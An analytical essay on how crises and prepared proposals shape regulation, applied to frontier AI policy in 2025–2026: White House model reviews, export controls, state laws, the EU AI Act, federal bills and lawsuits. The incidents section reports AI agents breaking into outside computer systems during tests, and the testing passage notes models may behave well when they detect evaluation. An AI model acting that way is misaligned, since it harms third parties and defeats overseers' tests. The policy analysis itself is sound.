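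Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs and predicts that a strong AI law will pass early in 2027. The newly elected members don't take their seats until January, so they haven't yet cast any votes that could test his view. President Trump would also have to sign the bill. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028. Its founders could easily replace everything it has spent, so a legislator facing a difficult primary still has some reason to be wary of it.

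## Crises and prepared proposals

Many of the laws that restrain dangerous products were passed after a disaster. Unlike elections, disasters don't come on a known date, so campaigners who expect AI to cause one, or a bad enough scare, have to decide which proposals to have ready.

### Kingdon's three streams

The standard account of such moments comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who conducted 247 interviews with American officials, congressional aides, lobbyists and researchers in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials notice from statistics, complaints or accidents that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft solutions, argue about them and discard most of them, often with no particular problem in view. The political stream consists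 of elections, changes of staff, the national mood and pressure from organised groups.

A policy window is a short period in which all three coincide. Somebody usually has to join them, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They spend years on a proposal, then attach it to whatever problem is worrying officials. Windows close quickly, because attention moves on or officials feel they have done enough. Drafting a workable policy takes much longer, so anyone who starts when the window opens will probably be too late.

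A focusing event, which is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem, can open a policy window. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland added that these events are rare, that they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Slow growth in concern has none of these features. For example, Americans grew more worried about AI for years, but senators never had to respond to that worry on any particular day.

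Birkland also found that an event has little effect unless people are ready to use it. After earthquakes, Congress heard from an organised community of seismologists and engineers who wanted safer buildings. No such community existed for hurricanes, and the hearings after them were mostly about relief.

This suggests that campaigners who can't get anything passed now should write the bill, win over the specialists and wait for a crisis. Even though they can't choose when it comes, they can influence what officials adopt in response. The economist Milton Friedman made the same argument in 1982, writing that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". MIRI's model treaty, written while the political will to adopt it is still lacking, makes most sense as part of this strategy.

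Kingdon's model fits any outcome once the outcome is known. If a law passes, the streams must have met, and if it fails, one must have been missing. A fair test needs predictions that could turn out wrong. If prepared proposals matter, a law passed after a crisis should resemble a text written before the crisis, even in parts that have little to do with it. The same shock should also change policy less in places where nobody had prepared a proposal.

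### Thalidomide and the drug bill of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Democrat from Tennessee, began hearings on the American drug industry in December 1959, focusing mainly on high prices. His 1961 bill would have required companies to license their patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that a drug worked before selling it. The existing law, which Congress passed in 1938 after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, required evidence only of safety, and a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee, with help from President Kennedy's officials, removed most of the important provisions in Kefauver's bill.

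By then thalidomide, a sedative sold in dozens of countries, had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. Its German maker had withdrawn it in November 1961. In the United States, the government reviewer Frances Kelsey had held up the application for more than a year because she found the safety evidence inadequate, but the applicant had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. Few Americans knew about this until July 15, 1962, when Morton Mintz told Kelsey's story, which he had gotten from Kefauver's staff, in the *Washington Post*. Kennedy soon asked for a stronger bill, both houses passed one unanimously, and he signed it in October.

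The law resembled the text Kefauver had prepared. Congress required proof that drugs were effective mainly because that rule was already in the bill. The requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative, and Kelsey had already kept the drug off the market under the old rules. But Congress did not restore compulsory licensing, which was central to Kefauver's complaint about prices. The crisis helped only the provisions that politicians could present as an answer to it.

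Advocates seldom cause a crisis, but they can sometimes decide when the public hears about it. The American uproar over thalidomide began when Kefauver's staff found a journalist to report the story, eight months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany.

The law changed drug development by requiring companies to run controlled trials. When the government reviewed some 3,400 older products, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half. Critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the law probably explains only part of it.

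### Fukushima and Germany's nuclear exit

German campaigners had been organising against nuclear power for decades before the Fukushima accident in 2011 helped their cause. In 1975 thousands of people occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the south-west, and the utility never built it. Opponents of nuclear power helped found the Green Party in 1980. After the Greens entered the national government in 1998, they negotiated a phase-out with the electricity companies. It became law in 2002 and would have closed the last reactor in about 2022. But in autumn 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years.

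On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The next day about 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and a nearby nuclear plant, in a protest planned before the accident. Within days Merkel suspended the extension of reactor lifetimes and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Two weeks later her party still lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, after 58 years in power, to a Green-led coalition. On June 30 the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and to shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

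France, Britain and the United States kept their reactors after the Fukushima accident. That fits the prediction that a shock changes less where campaigners have not laid the groundwork, but the countries also differed in how much they relied on nuclear power. France got about three-quarters of its electricity from it and Germany less than a quarter, so a phase-out would have cost France far more.

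Fukushima's effect depends on which earlier law it is compared with. The accident brought the end of German nuclear power forward by more than a decade compared with the law in force in February 2011. Compared with the 2002 law, it closed eight old reactors some years early but left the final date about where the Greens had put it. Harrison's estimate that protest made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely seems low, because the movement had supplied both the plan that Merkel returned to and a party that was taking votes from hers.

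The exit also caused deaths, according to the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, they used hourly power plant data to estimate how the German grid would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the exit cost about $12 billion a year and caused about 1,100 deaths a year from extra air pollution. In the version published in 2022, they lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths. In both versions, the cost was much greater than the benefit to Germany of avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of an accident.

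The estimate's weakest assumption is that Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms without the phase-out. Renewable output roughly doubled between 2010 and 2017. If the decision to give up nuclear power encouraged some of that growth, wind and solar replaced more of the lost nuclear output than assumed, and the estimate is too high. The fact that Germany burned less coal in 2017 than in 2010 is a weaker objection, because it could have burned even less with its reactors running.

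Merkel's government reversed its policy in under four months. The campaigners had a plan ready for closing reactors, but a quick decision leaves a country little time to ask what will replace whatever it gives up.

### The American turn of 2026

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that speech to show how completely the government's position had changed by May 2026.

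The change began on April 7, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said surpassed human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only selected customers could use it. Some in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, according to PBS's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. But David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser and a persistent critic of Anthropic, said people should "take this seriously". After a White House briefing, Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, as Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) report in *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. On April 17 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Axios noted that the government was fighting the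 company in court at the time.

In early May officials were discussing a formal review of new models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared it to drug approval, which Congress had strengthened after thalidomide. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The White House then invited company leaders to watch Trump sign an order on May 21, but called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning to warn that voluntary review could become licensing.

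Trump signed a version of it on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to use a classified benchmark to decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

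Ten days later the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. On June 9 the company had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon's chief executive, on a call about something else, mentioned this to White House officials, who sent him to Bessent. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. The Commerce Department then required a licence before any foreigner, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

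The department had never before treated access to an AI model as an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the decision. On June 26 the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

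The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. This was the first such request to an American company before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed but said it would have preferred an open launch. After the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, OpenAI released it to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official denied this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials and said his company had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

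Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished its voluntary testing framework by the order's deadline of August 1 but would not say what was in it or who had seen it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month the White House added a voluntary accord with the industry (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

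By October, Adam Conner, who works for a left-leaning think tank, was calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He had already made the case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will treat the next request as an order. People who rarely agree with Conner had reached similar conclusions. Adam Thierer, a libertarian, said in June that the vetting was "not voluntary at all", according to the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

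The effect on development was much smaller than the effect on sales. Anthropic's two models were unavailable to most users for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it reached OpenAI's first partners. The order concerns access to finished models, not the training of new ones. By the end of August, OpenAI was training a more powerful system.

### Incidents as triggers

Campaigners have long expected that a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to frighten people but not to end civilisation, would bring stricter rules. The nearest thing to one came in the summer of 2026, when AI companies disclosed that their agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic reported four such incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*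 (2026) that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

The incidents can't explain the change in White House policy, because nearly all of that change had happened by the time Anthropic disclosed them. They were also weak focusing events, because the public heard about them from the companies well after the fact and could see little damage. The incidents did lead developers to pause some training for a while, which neither the June order nor the export controls had done.

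The disclosures also gave advocates a reason to promote a specific proposal. LawAI, a legal think tank, then called for a law requiring companies to report serious incidents and for the government to have the power to investigate them. Mackenzie Arnold, its managing director for American policy, wanted this "in place before the next major incident". Bills on frontier AI were already before Congress, so lawmakers would have more proposals ready for a worse incident than they had for Mythos.

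### Why the White House changed course

The capability shock is the most obvious explanation, but the outcome also depended on who had influence with the president. Mythos could do something alarming that earlier models could not, and officials who had dismissed the danger saw it demonstrated. The timing fits this explanation, as do the restrictions on OpenAI's model. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, gives Mythos as the cause. But Mythos was just as capable on May 21, when Trump refused to sign the order, as on June 2, when he signed it. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Sacks and his ally Sriram Krishnan were losing influence by June, and Bessent, who took the risk seriously, was gaining it.

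Years of advocacy explain the content of the policy better than its timing, since much of the June order had already been proposed or put into practice. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) recounts that under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a new government institute test their models early. Trump's officials renamed the institute in 2025, and it tested GPT-5.6 a year later. Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had also proposed a period for the government to "kick the tires" of new models before release.

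But officials took only the part of these ideas that dealt with hacking. The order does not mention loss of human control over AI, which is what most of the campaigners fear. Some of the pressure also came from outside the AI safety movement. In May, for example, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters wrote to the president to ask for mandatory tests.

Advocacy may have mattered more through its influence on Anthropic. The company held Mythos back, called it dangerous and worked with the security agencies, as people worried about AI risk had urged developers to do. If a less cautious company had built such a model first and put it on sale, officials might have learned about it from an attack.

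Some observers think the government mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business. Thierer said the priority had become "taking down Anthropic". Hostility would help explain why Anthropic got a 90-minute ultimatum while OpenAI got a request, but not the June order, which applies to every developer.

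Officials also had a security reason for singling out Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that the NSA was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The two motives are hard to separate because the same people held both. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth openly disliked Anthropic, and TechCentral.ie reports that he was also among those most worried about China obtaining models like Mythos.

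Officials improvised because they had no earlier rules to follow. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said that officials had dismissed the risks and so had done "no preparatory work" and hired no experts, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan was not neutral, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had made a similar point before the event, which makes their warning better evidence than his explanation. On May 26, when the order seemed dead, they warned that without a settled process the White House would respond to a dangerous public release with whatever it could "cook up in short order". The export controls followed 17 days later.

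Mythos probably determined when policy changed, and existing testing arrangements determined much of what the June order contained. This roughly fits Kingdon's model. The export controls fit it less well, since nobody had prepared them as a way to govern AI models, yet they affected companies more than the order did. When a prepared proposal is voluntary and officials want to stop something the same evening, they will use whatever legal power they already have.

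Better evidence could change this assessment. If White House papers from before April 7 contained plans for reviewing models, the capability shock would deserve less credit. Drafts of the order would show whose wording survived. If a company on friendly terms with the president built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and officials let the company release it freely, hostility towards Anthropic would look much more important. The framework would show whether one threshold applies to every developer. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration later declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

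## Laws and lawsuits

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered two of Anthropic's models offline, then issued a second order allowing them back, within three weeks. A statute takes much longer to pass, but officials can't drop it as soon as their priorities change, so most campaigners want laws. How much a law could change a developer's conduct depends on what it requires.

### How laws can act on a developer

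A disclosure law makes companies publish what they do about safety. Journalists, regulators and employees can then compare a company's promises with its conduct, and the company may behave better to avoid embarrassment or a fine. The law fails if nobody can check what the company published. It also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because those are harder to break.

Mandatory testing produces evidence that the developer did not select. But testers find only the dangers they look for, and a capable model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. A testing firm may also be lenient with a developer it wants to keep as a client.

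Under a licensing law, a developer cannot release a model, or perhaps even train it, until an official approves. Opponents of AI could then stop a model by preventing a decision, just as opponents of GM crops in Europe could stop a crop. But the officials may depend on the companies for expertise and approve whatever the companies submit. If the licence covers only release, a company can also use a dangerous model for its own research without approval.

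Liability lets people sue for the harm a model does to them. Officials don't have to foresee the danger, because the developer, which knows the model best, has a reason to spend money to avoid paying damages. This incentive is too weak for the largest harms, because a developer can lose only what it has, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to sue. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the danger.

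In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk they took as well as the injury they caused. The remedy works only if smaller accidents happen before a catastrophe, and judges would have to estimate how likely each accident was to have become one.

A government could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which is the most direct way for a law to affect the pace of development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach AI above a specified level. Regulators would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't game. Compute is easier to measure, but if better algorithms doubled what the same chips could do each year, capabilities would keep growing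 under a fixed cap on compute.

The usual objection to limiting AI development is that China would overtake any country that did so. Lifland and colleagues answer that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and the algorithms they could steal would be less advanced. This argument holds only while Chinese companies are behind. Lifland and colleagues spent less than a week on their proposals and call them tentative.

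### California's two bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed its successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. ITIF, a technology think tank, warned in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill would hinder AI development in California, where much of it takes place, and encourage other states to write conflicting rules.

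Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 was that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't be the whole reason for his veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 also demanded less than SB 1047. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

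| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down | Nothing comparable |
| Outside audits | Every year | Optional, but companies must disclose any outside evaluator's role |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's compute cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

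For a model that used $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties, and less for larger companies.

SB 53 still requires large developers to publish a framework each year explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The law also requires them to follow that framework. All frontier developers must publish a report before they release a model, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

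The defeat of SB 1047 helped produce SB 53. After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They recommended "trust but verify", and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow their advice, according to Tran's *Governing Frontier AI* (2025). Some opponents of SB 1047 praised the new bill, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Dean Ball. The state senate had already approved SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*.

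But a bill this modest might have passed even without an earlier defeat, since it mostly required what the more careful companies already did. Its smaller demands hardly reduced the industry's opposition. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against SB 53, and that Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly. In a story carried by the Kiowa County Press, an executive of a software trade association called the bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome". Legislators added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote.

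*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The campaign for SB 1047 probably led California to pass a law sooner, but one without most of the provisions that could have blocked a developer's actions.

### New York and Illinois

New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments brought the text close to California's, dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. A new state office will oversee developers, who must still report incidents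 within 72 hours. The law does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026, concludes that the strictest approaches failed in the states while more modest ones became law. Illinois is a partial exception because its SB 315, which became law in 2026, requires the outside audits that California and New York had abandoned.

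CSIS also judged that SB 1047's "kill switch", a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, had lost support. The idea came back within weeks. In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies. By October, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". SB 1047 may have proposed the idea two years early, but legislators could equally have thought of an off switch independently after AI agents broke into other companies' computers.

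### The fight over preemption

A state law can affect the whole industry because few developers would give up customers in California or New York to avoid it. Companies that dislike state laws therefore ask Congress to override them.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senators had been much more evenly divided than that margin suggests until a compromise between two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, collapsed the day before. Once the ban was certain to lose, even Cruz, its chief sponsor, voted to remove it.

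Trump tried again that December with an executive order. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An executive order can't override a state law by itself, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

In 2026, proposals to preempt state AI laws began to include federal safety rules in return. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call cited, the bill would have "federalized" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in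 July, with independent audits and incident reporting under a single national standard, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By September, senators were negotiating over a bill that combined preemption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

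Each offer was better for safety campaigners than the last, but Democrats expected to win the midterms and had little reason to accept. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats considered the FRONTIER Act a "nonstarter" because it would preempt state laws. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not signed on to it so far.

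Federal preemption could make AI more dangerous if Congress overrides state laws and replaces them with something weaker, or with nothing. But one strong federal law would restrain developers more than three weak state laws, and companies would spend less to comply with a single set of rules.

### Europe's AI Act

The European Union went further than any American state. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply.

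Companies lobbied hard over these duties. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, then took the remark back within days. That November the French, German and Italian governments, two of which had promising AI start-ups to protect, proposed that developers of such models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Negotiators kept binding rules but confined the strictest to the most powerful models. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed postponing the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

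Those duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

It's too early to judge the Act by its fines. Under a comparable law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine. At that speed, a case that began in August 2026 would end in the summer of 2028.

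### Have these laws changed what developers do?

Laws have changed what developers publish. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced the company's compliance plan in December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. SB 53 probably mattered most to companies that had published least, such as xAI, which Tran says had been criticized for opaque safety testing.

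Fuller documents are weak evidence that models are safer. The Future of Life Institute found that the new frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Large developers also now keep two sets of rules, as the news site TensorFeed points out. They write one for regulators and can revise the other, which is voluntary, whenever they like. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally was in its voluntary policy, and the company dropped that promise in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force.

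That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own tests had given the model that rating. Control Plane Labs' *They asked for regulation* calls the release the law's "first test". OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of a rule that OpenAI had written for itself. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, and Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned before the law took effect that it provided no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

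None of this shows that a developer trained a model differently, or delayed or cancelled a release, because of SB 53. In the clearest European example, Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some new models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty, but the dispute was mainly about data protection law, and Meta released them elsewhere. The Commerce Department's export controls had a larger visible effect on releases than any law written for AI.

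Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its purpose is to produce evidence for stronger laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed, and that reports from companies help them decide. One author now works for Anthropic, and another for California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

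For this to work, officials have to learn about the right incidents. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, companies must report a loss of control if it causes injury or major property damage. They might not have to report an agent breaking into another company's computers if nobody was harmed, although the incident would be a useful warning. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

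### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
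| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government may block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary may block a dangerous model |
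| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Regulator may require them |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

FRONTIER requires the least of developers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the bill that Anthropic circulated in October was weaker than even the original FRONTIER Act. MONITOR would turn the informal approvals of summer 2026 into a formal licensing system.

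SAFE goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which a licence for release doesn't require. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under SAFE, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the office that tested GPT-5.6, could make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

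Officials would not be obliged to use these powers, and an administration that feared losing to China could choose not to. If companies could propose their own bounds, much would also depend on whether the office could reject lenient ones.

Most of SAFE's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that most industry leaders expect hugely powerful AI within about two years. The rules might therefore take effect after the systems they were written for have arrived. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. That would help in a crisis, but it would also give a broader power to the department that shut off Anthropic's models while the company was feuding with the government.

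SAFE was still a discussion draft in early December, and bills that this Congress doesn't pass expire in January. The main obstacle is likely to be winning Republican votes. Adam Thierer, the libertarian critic of the White House's vetting, said in October that there would be no compromise without preemption. Maloy's support suggests that Thierer may be wrong about some Republicans. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Jacobs's office, Maloy praised the bill because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

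### What happened with social media

Congress has been angry at technology companies before. Platformer columnist Newton recounts that members questioned social media executives for about four years from 2018. The whistleblower Frances Haugen gave Congress tens of thousands of pages of Meta's internal documents, and a House subcommittee wrote a 450-page report on competition. Congress passed no privacy law or new antitrust law, and although it banned TikTok, nobody enforced the ban.

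Newton thinks the main problem was that legislators never agreed on what they wanted. The frontier AI bills are more specific, which is a good sign, but a specific bill with wide support can still fail. In July 2024 the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3, and the House never voted on it. Schiff (2026) wrote "We failed on social media (and still are)" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, less than three months before he introduced MONITOR.

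The courts did more. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from most suits over what their users post. Plaintiffs got around it by suing over the products' design, which they called addictive, and juries in Los Angeles and New Mexico agreed. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement worth roughly $17 billion with the states. It also accepted time limits and notification curfews for teenagers, which were among the protections Congress had failed to pass.

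The money equaled about a month of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to the product may matter more. They came eight years after the hearings began. Advocacy produced almost no federal law, but the hearings may have contributed to this result in court, because state attorneys general announced a joint investigation of Instagram within weeks of Haugen's testimony.

### Suits against AI companies

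Plaintiffs suing AI companies may have an easier start, because Section 230 may not cover words that a company's own model produces. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead in May 2025. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations that November and agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16 when he died, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

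This is better evidence of changed conduct than anything that followed SB 53, and the changes came within about a year of each suit. But the companies were under other pressure too. By the time Character.AI acted, federal regulators were investigating companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and senators had proposed to bar minors from using them.

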